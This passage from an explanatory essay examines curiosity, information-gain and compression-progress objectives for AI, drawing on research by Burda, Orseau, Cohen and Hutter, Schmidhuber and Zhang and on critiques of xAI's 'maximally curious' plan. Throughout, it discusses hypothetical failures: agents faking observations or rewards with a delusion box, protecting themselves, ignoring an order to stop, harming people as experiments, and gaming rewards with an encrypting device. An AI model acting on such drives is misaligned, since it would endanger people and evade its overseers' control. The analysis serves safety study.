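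It is also not entirely neutral. Someone has to decide how much certainty is enough, and whether one clear request settles the matter or the person must repeat it after a year. A community that regards doubt as a temptation to overcome would not want an assistant to preserve a novice's option to leave every time he wavered. Kanwal and Tran say that their constraints are normative choices and not the only correct ones. They add that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when addiction or discrimination has already shaped what those people want.

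The default amounts to a commitment to autonomy only if it still protects people's options when little or no uncertainty remains. Suppose an assistant is justifiably 99% sure that a student would be happier as a nurse than as an actor. The calculation above would let it secretly discard her application to drama school, because waiting for her to decide would do more expected harm than the 1% risk of error. People who find this outrageous think the choice belongs to her even if someone else could predict the better answer. They would need a rule that protects her options even when the assistant is certain, and they would have to justify that rule by the value of autonomy.

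## Curiosity: rewards for surprise and for learning

A curiosity objective makes learning the goal, rather than a means to something else, as it is for an assistant that delays an irreversible choice until it knows what someone wants. An AI with this objective doesn't need to know what anyone wants. There are two main ways to turn curiosity into a reward.

The simpler one is prediction error. The agent has a model that predicts what it will observe next, and it earns more the less the model expected what happened:

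surprise = −log₂ p(x_{t+1} | x_t, a_t)

Here x_t is what the agent observes at step t, and a_t is its action. Empower uses the same measure of surprise for the next piece of code.

The other is information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If w(h) is the probability the agent gives to hypothesis h before the observation and w′(h) the probability afterwards, then

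information gain = sum over h of w′(h) · log₂ [w′(h) / w(h)]

Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the coin lands tails, the agent learns that it is fair and gains 1 bit of information. If it lands heads, the probability that it is two-headed rises only from 1/2 to 2/3, and the agent gains 0.08 bits.

Before the flip, the agent's expected gain is the mutual information between the kind of coin and the result. This excludes any unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew which coin it had.

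### A screen that shows coin flips

Suppose an agent watches a screen that shows flips of a fair coin all day. It initially considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely, and half of the flips it sees are heads.

| Flips already seen | Surprise at the next flip | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
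| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.0007 bits |

An agent rewarded for surprise earns 1 bit per flip of a fair coin forever, so it has no reason to leave unless something else is even less predictable. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. An agent rewarded for information gain soon does better elsewhere, because after a thousand flips it has almost nothing left to learn about the coin.

Information gain still depends on the designer's choices. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes knowledge as an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior", where the model class is the list of hypotheses and the prior is the agent's starting beliefs. An agent that starts with the beliefs it would have after 2,000 balanced flips expects to gain only 0.0004 bits from its first real flip, compared with 0.28 for the agent in the table. An agent whose hypotheses are all about the coin learns nothing from a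 person walking past the screen.

### Curious agents in video games

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. The agents received no reward for points and no signal that a game had ended, but the better version still scored more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on many copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. When curious agents played both sides of *Pong*, their rallies eventually became so long that they broke the game's emulator.

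The agents also learned to avoid dying. In *Breakout*, the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict as the game goes on. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. The agent avoided dying only because this predictable wall earned it less reward. If dying had led to an unfamiliar level, the same reward would have encouraged it.

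Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in these games because designers build them to lead players from one new thing to the next. In a few games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, some curious agents did worse than random play. The experiment is good evidence that curiosity can lead to skilled behaviour, but mainly in environments that people designed to reward it.

The results also depended on how the program described the screen. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated their errors. The version that reached 75% used a network trained to guess the agent's last action from two successive screens. Such a network keeps information about what the agent directly controls and may drop other things, even important ones. An agent that described the world this way might take no interest in a person it could not affect.

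The researchers tested the noisy-television problem in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, and curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that the agents could switch to a random channel. The curious agents learned far more slowly, although some still learned to reach the reward consistently after long training.

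#### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed a curiosity reward meant to avoid the television problem. A neural network with fixed random settings turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The agent is rewarded for the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks with repetition. The first network always gives the same list for the same screen, so chance plays no part in what the second network has to predict. The coin screen would soon stop producing reward because it shows only two pictures, although a television that never repeated a picture might hold the agent for longer.

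The method did especially well on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which points are rare and traps are common. Without any reward for points, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. When they were also rewarded for points, they averaged 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning method without curiosity. An agent rewarded for points and ordinary prediction error averaged only 400. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it through the door.

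Two other results matter for safety. First, agents without a reward for points explored more when they also counted the curiosity rewards they could earn after a "game over". The researchers argue that this makes sense in a game, where an agent that dies loses only the time needed to play back to the same place. Second, once the agents had collected the points they could reliably get, they often began to put themselves in danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such moments stayed interesting because they are hard to reach and the agents had seen few of them, which would mean that a reward for rare experiences can favour dangerous ones.

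### Curiosity bonuses for language models

By 2025, researchers were using similar rewards to train language models to reason. In the usual method, a model attempts problems with checkable answers and gets a reward for each correct one. It often settles on a narrow range of approaches too early, and a curiosity bonus is meant to keep it trying others.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, give a bonus for answers that the model itself considers improbable:

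total reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α · B)

Here r is the reward for correctness, and B is the average surprise of the words in the answer. The numbers ω, κ and α set the size of the bonus and its upper limit. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω at 1 and κ at 2. The bonus is then at most 0.5, so an unusual correct answer can earn up to 1.5 and an unusual wrong one up to −0.5. Without the limit, the model might learn to write improbable nonsense. The method can also use a second measure of uncertainty, and it raised scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, by about 3 percentage points.

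Other methods needed similar precautions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards steps in an argument to which the model assigned a low probability, with a penalty to stop a few very improbable words from dominating the reward. *Count Counts* (2025) estimates how often the model has followed a line of reasoning before and gives a bonus for rare ones, but keeps the task reward alongside it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats such bonuses as one of five ways to help a model explore.

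Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, whose co-authors include Schmidhuber, argue that much of this work does not deserve the name. A bonus for improbable answers measures surprise at the model's own words, not at how the world responds to its actions. They would call an agent curious only if it does four things:

1. It predicts how its surroundings will respond to what it does.
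2. It improves those predictions from what it observes.
3. It chooses actions from which it expects to learn.
4. It keeps what it has learned after the original observations have left its working text.

For example, a curious agent investigating a new material would keep several rival hypotheses and run the experiment most likely to tell them apart. An agent that simply generated many ideas and tested them in any order would not count as curious. The phone assistant in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) probably wouldn't either. When it is uncertain about an unfamiliar app, it learns something useful by looking up reference material rather than by experimenting with the app.

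Amayuelas and colleagues add a fifth requirement for open-ended research, that the agent choose its own questions. An objective that ignores human values matters most here, because no person has chosen the topic. All five requirements concern how an agent learns, so an agent could meet them all while running an experiment that any ethics committee would reject.

None of this shows what a language model would do with curiosity as its main goal. In Dai and colleagues' method, for example, success means getting a checkable answer right, and curiosity only affects how the model searches for that answer.

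### Agents that want only knowledge

Theorists have considered agents with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to learn. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau proposed one that, unlike the idealised reward maximiser AIXI, does not need somebody to define its rewards. It begins with every computable world that could be the real one, giving more weight to worlds with shorter programs. It then chooses the actions it expects to rule out the most weight.

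Suppose one action would produce a red light in half of the remaining worlds, by weight, and a blue light in the other half. A second action would produce a red light in all of them. The agent takes the first action because either result rules out half the weight, while it would learn nothing from the second.

Mark Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked how such an agent would treat a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations with anything it likes. They compared four agents:

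| What the agent seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| A particular goal | Fakes the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Shows itself a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge | Does not use the box consistently |

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent can't fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into the box. This is an advantage over an ordinary reward, which a capable agent may learn to fake.

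Ring and Orseau then supposed that the world could also rewrite the agent's code. With a delusion box, the reward-seeking agent behaves like one whose only aim is to survive, because it can give itself full reward as long as its code stays the same. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects itself, because it can't investigate anything if something destroys it or replaces its code. But survival alone doesn't achieve its goal, so it still has to explore.

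They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a generally intelligent AI. Their argument, which they present as less rigorous than a proof, supports a narrower conclusion, because they judged each agent by whether it did what its designers intended, not by its effects on anyone else. An agent that can't satisfy its goal with a delusion box has to keep acting on the real world, where its actions can affect people.

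#### Noise and traps

The 2011 agent worked only in deterministic worlds. Orseau told Muehlhauser that it might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes this as seeking entropy rather than information.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved the problem with expected information gain. They show that their agent does not count noise as information and learns to predict even the results of actions it never takes. It also avoids inescapable traps.

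For example, suppose a button has a 50% chance of locking the agent in an empty room forever, and the agent can still learn 100 bits from the rest of the world. Pressing the button would give the agent 1 bit, by revealing whether it is a trap, but has a 50% chance of losing it the other 100. A patient agent therefore leaves the button alone until it has learned everything else. It then presses the button, because it has no other information to lose.

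The agent is cautious only about losing its own chances to learn. When the button would lock up a stranger instead, the agent has a reason not to press it only if it expects to learn more from the stranger outside the room than inside it.

### Why thorough exploration ends in destruction

Agents that seek rewards also need to explore, since an untried action might be the best one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent which explores enough to succeed in every possible world will be destroyed or incapacitated in a dangerous one.

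Let V* be the highest value an agent could expect from its present position, and V the value it gets from its own policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

V* − V → 0 as time goes on

with probability 1 in every computable world. This is a modest standard in one respect, because it doesn't penalise past mistakes. An agent stuck in a pit meets it by doing as well as anyone could in the pit. But the agent must meet it in every computable world, however strange.

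The proof also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning that nothing the agent can do will bring it almost perfect rewards forever. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action a number of times, say jumping off a roof, and never tries it again although it has endless opportunities.
2. There is another computable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more jump brings perfect rewards forever.
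3. The agent would miss those rewards in that world, so it would not be optimal there. To meet the standard in every world, it must therefore keep jumping, again and again without end.
4. If each jump has at least some fixed chance ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n jumps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

With a 1% risk per jump, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 jumps and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The only other possibility is that the agent loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent that can do much in the real world can nearly always find a way to destroy itself. They point out that a person can do so with just a pen, as staff at mental hospitals know.

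The paper also covers a weaker standard, under which the agent only has to be close to optimal on average over time. The conclusion is nearly the same, but applies to dangers that the agent regularly has the chance to bring about. The results cover Inq, an agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. For Inq and the other known agents of this kind, the conclusion holds even without the assumption about heaven.

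The theorem covers only what happens eventually, which may take a very long time, and no real system has a guarantee for every computable world. AIXI doesn't have one either, and may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable. For example, one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, but never tested it.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's curious agent avoids inescapable traps, because it isn't required to find the highest reward in every world and it weighs what a risky step would teach it against what it would lose. So the theorem doesn't show that every curious agent destroys itself. The danger comes from requiring an agent to rule out every possibility, however unlikely.

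The theorem's proof applies to any event that would show up in the agent's observations, including the poisoning of a reservoir, and not only to the agent's own destruction. If the agent keeps having a real chance to cause such an event, either the event eventually happens or the agent loses the ability to cause it. Because the agent has to test everything, the harm an experiment does to others gives it no lasting reason to stop.

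Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative called Mentee, which lets a mentor do the exploring. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. Otherwise it acts on what it already knows. They prove that if Mentee does not plan too far ahead, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often.

Information gain helps determine when Mentee explores, but the mentor decides what is safe to try. If the mentor is a surgeon, Mentee's experiments are limited to what the surgeon is willing to do. The concern for patients therefore comes from the surgeon's values, not from curiosity.

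### Elon Musk's proposal

When Elon Musk started the AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed to make its AI safe by making it "maximally curious". He argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be good for people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

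Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. He likes the goal of understanding the universe, but not as the whole safety plan. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Even if it studied happy people first, it would eventually learn all it could about them and move on to something else.

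The AI might also prefer other ways to study people. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles and run simulations from then on. It might find sentient lizard-people more interesting than humans, or discover that the most complex thing about us is how our fingerprints form. Musk compared Earth with Mars, and Earth is surely more interesting, but a powerful AI would compare Earth as it is with whatever it could turn Earth into.

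Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly this goal. If developers reward every action that looks curious, the AI may explore lost cities and the moons of Neptune, but it might have learned to value knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. Such an AI would behave well until it was powerful enough to empty the solar system and thereby know everything about it. Or it might care only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would make the world harder to know.

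He also recommends an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop. An AI whose basic goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey the order to stop. Musk would still be imposing his values if he chose curiosity, since he would be the one choosing the AI's goal.

#### The best reply

Some of these objections depend on a poor definition of curiosity. Alexander worries that an AI might replace people with random noise because noise is more complex. That would be a danger if the AI were rewarded for surprise, but Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's agent doesn't count noise as information. An AI probably would gain more information from people than from static or moon rocks.

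A defender can also point out that such an agent avoids traps. Destroying humanity would be irreversible, and the AI can't know in advance everything it might have learned from people. People keep producing new languages, theories and jokes, so the AI would not run out of things to learn from them as quickly as it would from a rock. A simulation could replace them only if it were accurate enough, and the AI would need real people to check it against. A patient AI that understood this would have a strong reason to keep a human civilisation going, much as a biologist has a reason to protect a rainforest that nobody has fully catalogued.

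This is a good reply to the claim that a curious AI would quickly kill everyone. It doesn't show that the AI would keep everyone alive, or that anyone would live well. A biologist who wants to preserve a species may need only a few hundred animals in a reserve. The reply also weakens as the AI's models improve, because the AI would learn less from each further year of human history. And people need land and energy that the AI could use for other investigations.

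*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this last point about a superintelligence that valued truth above everything else, arguing that free, healthy and happy people are not an efficient way to produce truths. Musk had also described the AI as "maximally truth-seeking", which could mean that it never lies and corrects its mistakes. That would be much safer, because such an AI can leave people alone instead of using everything they own to discover as many truths as possible.

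The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* makes a related distinction between wanting truth because it helps with other goals and wanting it for its own sake. A doctor diagnosing a patient usually stops ordering tests when more of them would no longer help, whereas a maximally curious AI would continue.

### Being interesting and being treated well

An AI rewarded for information gain would favour people it can't yet predict. After a few months, it would have little left to learn from a man who has followed the same routine for thirty years. It could learn far more from an isolated tribe that outsiders have never met, although contact could bring diseases to which the tribe has no immunity. The AI could therefore earn the most reward by studying the people who most want to be left alone.

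The objective also favours some treatments over others. Suppose an AI is unsure whether a village could cope without its water supply and gives it a 50% chance. If it cuts off the water and watches, it expects to learn 1 bit about the answer. If it leaves the water on, it learns nothing about the question. Now suppose it is 99% sure that the village would not cope. The experiment is then worth only 0.08 bits, so the AI may not bother. People would be safest from harms whose results the AI could already predict, and most at risk from those it was unsure about. (Even a predictable disaster might have details worth studying.)

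Being studied can benefit people. Curiosity leads medical researchers to cures, and an AI that understood someone well could help them better. But researchers also ask for consent, stop trials that are hurting people and tell participants that they may leave, even though each of these rules can reduce what a study discovers. A purely curious AI would follow them only when doing so improved its data, for example because frightened people behave unnaturally. It would lose that reason if it could watch people without their knowledge.

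Developers could require the AI to obtain consent before it studies anyone. They would then have to decide what counts as consent, who may give it for a child, and whether people may refuse when the research would save thousands of others.

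## Compression progress as a measure of what is interesting

Compression progress is another way to reward an agent for learning. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it has ever observed or done and keeps looking for shorter ways to store it. Whenever it finds one, it earns

reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is the whole history up to the latest observation, and C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to store h with compressor p, including the length of p. The agent has to test both compressors on the same history, or the reward would change merely because new data arrived.

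Suppose an agent has recorded the height of the tide every hour for a year, at 10 bits per reading, or 87,600 bits in all. It then discovers how the tide follows the moon. The rule takes 2,000 bits to write down and leaves 3 bits of correction per reading, so the record shrinks to 28,280 bits and the agent's reward is the 59,320 bits saved. In the second year the rule works just as well, but the agent gets no reward because its compressor no longer improves. Random 10-bit numbers would give it no reward either, since no amount of study would let it store them in fewer bits.

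Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who needs few bits to store it, and interesting while that number is falling. He thinks this accounts for much of human culture. Newton's law of gravity shortens the record of every falling apple, and Einstein's theory shortens the list of exceptions to Newton. Someone choosing a song avoids one they have just heard ten times or one in a completely strange style, because neither contains a new pattern they could quickly learn. Which songs these are depends on the listener, and people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schönberg more. A joke combines familiar ideas so that the whole takes fewer bits than its parts would separately.

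The theory explains why people tire of a puzzle they have solved, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. Schmidhuber mentions the grin he saw in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling, and proposes experiments in which people would rate their enjoyment as their predictions improved. He also excludes pleasures that have other sources, such as a hot bath or a song that recalls a first kiss. The exclusion is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because if someone still loves a song after a thousand hearings, a defender can attribute the pleasure to another source.

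Looks (2010) adds, in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, that people are too impatient to maximise compression progress. Suppose a reader gets an immediate reward of 4 from turning to the last page of a detective novel, or a reward of 6 after two hours from reading the book properly, and divides the value of any reward t hours away by 1 + t. Ten hours beforehand, the two options are worth 4/11 and 6/13, so the reader plans to read the book properly. With the book in hand, they are worth 4 and 2, so the reader turns to the last page. Looks suggests that people most enjoy works that stop them from using up the reward too fast, as a film in a cinema does.

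### The data, the compressor and the computing budget

Schmidhuber's framework does not specify which data the agent collects, which compressor it uses or how much computing power it has. He accepts that agents which differ in these respects will find different things interesting. A person who builds such an agent therefore influences its interests without naming any of them.

The choice of data matters because the reward is measured in bits, and some kinds of data contain far more bits than others. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 75 billion bits a minute. An agent that shortens one minute of it by 0.1%, perhaps by predicting how leaves flicker, saves 75 million bits. The complete works of Shakespeare take only about 45 million bits as plain text, so no insight into Shakespeare could earn as large a reward for compressing that text. An agent with a camera might therefore learn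 mostly about leaves, while one that can only read would have to learn about something else.

The compressor determines which patterns the agent can notice. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π, which a program that only counts how often digits follow each other cannot distinguish from a random string. A short program can generate all of the digits, so an agent able to search for such programs could earn a large reward from them.

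The designer also has to decide how much computing time should count. In one version of the measure, halving the time a compressor needs counts as much as shortening the compressor by 1 bit. In another, time is ignored. This choice can determine whether a string is worth millions of bits to the agent or almost none.

### A device that encrypts zeros

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI in New York. The talk's title, given in Razib Khan's blog post *Singularity Summit 2009*, mentions a principle behind curiosity, art, science and humour, but not morality or safety. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, recalled in a 2016 talk that Schmidhuber had offered better compression of data from the environment as the only goal an AI would need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published that talk as *AI Alignment*. Schmidhuber's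 2008 paper makes a weaker claim. It treats compression progress as a useful drive alongside other rewards, and openly ignores the possibility that curiosity does harm.

Yudkowsky replied during the questions that something other than science would earn far more of this reward. With some illustrative numbers, his counterexample works as follows:

1. A device outside the agent picks a random 128-bit key and keeps it hidden.
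2. The device encrypts a million zeros with the key and shows the agent the result. It looks like a million coin flips, so the agent's compressor can't shorten it and the history grows by a million bits.
3. The device reveals the key.
4. The agent replaces the string with a note that it consists of a million zeros encrypted with this key. The note takes 128 bits for the key and a short program for the cipher, so the agent saves nearly a million bits at once.
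5. The device picks a new key and starts again. The agent already has the cipher program, so it saves even more in later rounds.

A scientific law that shortens a million bits of data by 10% saves 100,000 bits. One round with the device therefore earns the agent almost as much reward as ten such discoveries, though the agent learns only a random number. A law that applies to more data saves more bits, but the agent can also get longer strings from the device.

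Adding up the rewards over an agent's life shows why the device does so well. If later rewards count as much as early ones, the total depends on two quantities (apart from the length of the compressor the agent started with):

total reward = bits needed to store each observation when it arrived − bits needed to store everything at the end

The ideal experience therefore looks completely random when it arrives and later compresses to almost nothing. The encrypted zeros fit this description almost perfectly, so an agent could hardly get more reward per bit in any other way. Scientific data fit it only partly, because some are predictable from the start and some remain noise forever.

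Yudkowsky sees this as an example of a general problem with simple goals. Schmidhuber looked for things that would score highly and thought of science and art, which he already valued. A powerful AI would search a much larger set of possibilities and would have no reason to stop at the ones people like.

### Why the device works only on limited agents

Steve Rayhawk made a similar criticism in 2009, according to Looks. His example uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string that looks random. An agent first stores the whole string, then reads the seed and replaces the string with the seed and the generator. The agent can get as much reward as it likes by using longer seeds and strings, although most people would find the exercise very boring.

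Looks points out that the trick fails if the measure of compression ignores computing time. The agent can then store the beginning of the string together with a program that tries every possible seed until one matches. That description is already short, so learning the seed saves nothing. The trick also produces very little compression progress if the measure counts time but adds only 1 bit for each doubling. In the example with the device, trying all 2¹²⁸ keys would add roughly 128 bits to the total, so revealing the key could save a few hundred bits at most.

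No real agent can carry out this search, however, because it would take more than ten trillion years at a billion billion keys a second. Schmidhuber intends his principle for agents with limited computing power, which are the agents the device can reward. An ideal agent rewarded for information gain would not have this problem, because the key is the only thing it doesn't know, so it could learn at most 128 bits.

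Looks proposes weighting the data by importance. Compressing books or images of faces would then count, but compressing a pseudorandom string would not. He considers this less elegant but perhaps more practical, and closer to how people work, since much of what interests them concerns other people.

These weights are value judgements, like weights on a person's options. An ornithologist, a priest and a trader would weight birdsong, scripture and stock prices differently. The weights would also have to be quite subtle. If books count, the agent could have the device encrypt a library that the agent already knows and then reveal the key. The agent would save almost as much as with the zeros, even though the data really are books.

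### Can the proposal survive the counterexample?

A defender could point out that many limited agents would never think of building such a device, including any whose compressor can't run a cipher even when it has the key. But an agent can earn the reward if it has enough computing power to run the cipher and too little to break it, and that range is very wide. An ordinary laptop can decrypt the million bits in a fraction of a second, but all the computers in the world could not find the key by trial and error. The agent may not even have to plan for the reward. It might come across an encrypted file and its password by accident, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a large reward.

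Another reply is that an agent can't surprise itself with a key it made. This is a good objection when the agent chooses the key itself. Schmidhuber's agent stores its own actions, so the key would be in its history before the string arrived. The string would then never take a million bits to store, and revealing the key would not shorten it further. The device avoids this objection by drawing the key from a physical source of randomness. Even if the agent knows exactly how the device works and that the string will decrypt to zeros, it can't shorten the string until it has the key.

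Designers could also measure progress only on data that the agent can't produce or alter. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) examines the common belief that the reward is credible because an agent earns it only by learning. It defends a version that measures progress on a "sealed audit". If the audit contains only fixed data from outside the agent's control, a device that the agent builds earns it no reward. But someone has to choose that data, and the agent has no reason to understand anything else.

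The most persuasive reply is that a drive can be reasonable in ordinary use even if maximizing it would be absurd. People enjoy crosswords, magic tricks and detective stories, in all of which someone hides a key and reveals it later, but few people give up everything else for them, because they also get hungry, lonely and tired. Schmidhuber likewise allows an agent to add curiosity to an external reward, and says that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside. A modest reward for compression progress could be quite useful in a robot that has other work to do.

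This defends the drive as one motive among several, with a limit on its size. Without a limit, an agent that earned 1,000 points a day for its work and a million from the device would stop working. It doesn't defend the proposal Yudkowsky attacked, that compression progress should be the only goal of a very capable AI. Good behaviour in a weak agent is poor evidence for that proposal, since the agent may do science only because it hasn't yet found anything that earns more points. A more capable agent would have a reason to build as many devices as it could, taking energy and materials from other uses.

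### Predicting what will be interesting

A further practical problem is that the formula rewards the agent only after it has done the work. A system that sets its own tasks has to decide what to study before it knows whether there is anything to learn. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, therefore defines interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect if it keeps studying something. This is close to what people mean when they call something interesting because they feel there is more to discover in it.

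They ask whether past progress can predict future progress. Suppose an agent tries longer and longer explanations of an object. Its last improvement came from an explanation of m bits, and it has now tried everything shorter than t bits. The chance that a longer explanation will bring another improvement is then roughly

2^−(t − m)

apart from a correction that depends on the object's length. Going ten bits past the last success without another one lowers the chance by a factor of about 1,000. The number and size of the earlier improvements hardly matter, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber contrast this with practical methods that rely mainly on how large the latest gain was.

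The result also depends on what kinds of object the agent expects to meet. The two researchers compare three starting assumptions, or priors:

- The length prior treats objects as if a monkey had typed them directly, so short strings are more likely.
- The algorithmic prior treats them as the output of programs that a monkey typed, so strings with short programs are more likely.
- The speed prior also favours short programs, but only if they run quickly.

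Suppose the best description so far is 20 bits longer than the explanations the agent has already tried. The expected further progress is about 95 times as large under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior. Under the speed prior it is close to zero, because the agent would already have found any fast explanation. Three agents with the same record of success, each using a different one of these priors, could therefore disagree about whether to continue.

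This theory measures effort on a scale that grows faster than any computer could follow, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran experiments. They ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple programming systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. The number of programs ranged from about 34 million in one system to 2.3 billion in another. The longer it had been since the last improvement, the less further progress there was on average. The results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory. These experiments support the general tendency, but the outputs of tiny programs are very unlike fields of research. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a long history of discoveries to matter more in subjects such as biology or the weather, where each answer tends to raise new questions.

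They also consider the objection that an agent should look at what an object is about, not only at its record of progress. They reply that knowing the content amounts to choosing a more specific prior, such as the expectation that long study of mathematical proofs will lead to progress. This is a fair answer about prediction, but a prior only estimates how much progress to expect, not whether the progress is worth having. Judged by recent progress, a device that has just revealed a key looks more promising than a rare disease on which nobody has made progress for thirty years.

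### Asking a language model what people find interesting

Other researchers have given up looking for a formula. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) worked with learning progress, a related measure that favours tasks on which an agent's success rate is changing. This steers the agent away from tasks that are far too easy or too hard, but it doesn't distinguish a new skill from a trivial variation. An agent might keep learning indefinitely to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Zhang and colleagues argue that every simple measure of interestingness has failed in a similar way, and that language models have already learned what people find interesting from human writing.

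They tested this in a version of Crafter without the survival part. They counted 15 of the game's tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The learning-progress method first gave each task a weight, which set its chance of being practised next. The language model GPT-3 then received a list of what the agent could already do and predicted which tasks people would find interesting. The program divided the weight of each task that GPT-3 labelled boring by 1,000.

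A second test used GPT-4 as the judge in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks such as fetching a ball or opening a door. The table gives the number of tasks that agents learned to complete at least 20% of the time, as a median over ten training runs per method.

| Method of choosing tasks | Crafter, interesting and boring | Crafter, interesting only | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
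| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The language model helped agents learn nearly all the interesting tasks, and more tasks overall, even though it marked most of the boring ones to be ignored, presumably because skills from the interesting tasks carried over. Agents did almost as well as they did with a hand-coded, perfectly accurate judge of which tasks were interesting. The method also beat learning progress alone when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or rewordings of them.

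These are strong results for the method, but the researchers decided beforehand which tasks were boring. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3's judgments matched theirs on tasks about collecting wood, which is an easy case. It also tests learning progress, not compression progress. A good compressor that had already learned how to collect six pieces of wood would save very little space by learning to collect seven, so it might have avoided these distractions, though not the encrypting device.

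In a third test, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. Agents again learned more tasks this way than with either of the other methods. But those methods used randomly generated tasks, most of which were too difficult, so the comparison is stronger evidence for choosing tasks of the right difficulty than for choosing interesting ones.

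Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended the approach so that a language model writes the code for new environments as well. The system keeps an archive of earlier tasks and shows the model a few related ones when it asks for a new task. A language model then judges whether the new task is novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile compared with the most similar tasks in the archive. The researchers liken this to a scientist who has an idea after reading a few papers and then checks the literature to see whether it is new.

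Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt that it will continue to. An AI may learn nothing from what a person finds instructive, and a language model has no special access to what it could learn next. It may also be unable to tell a promising direction from a dead end in areas people have never explored. The January 2026 preprint of their paper, *Position*, calls for systems that predict their own progress instead of relying on people to filter or create their data.

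If the aim is to learn as much as possible, they may well be right. Zhang and colleagues also want something else, since by "interesting" they mean roughly that a task is new enough and worth learning. Whether a task is worth learning is a value judgement, and OMNI takes that judgement from people. It doesn't represent everyone equally, because a language model's training text comes mostly from people who write a lot, and the researchers' prompt also tells the model to look for skills that are interestingly different. Such a model might reject folding a prayer shawl as another version of folding a towel.

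## Effective complexity and logical depth as measures of worth

An agent rewarded for compression progress loses interest in an object after understanding it. Effective complexity and logical depth are properties of the object itself, so they don't fall as people get used to it. Several writers have proposed such measures as a basis for ethics or as a goal for an AI.

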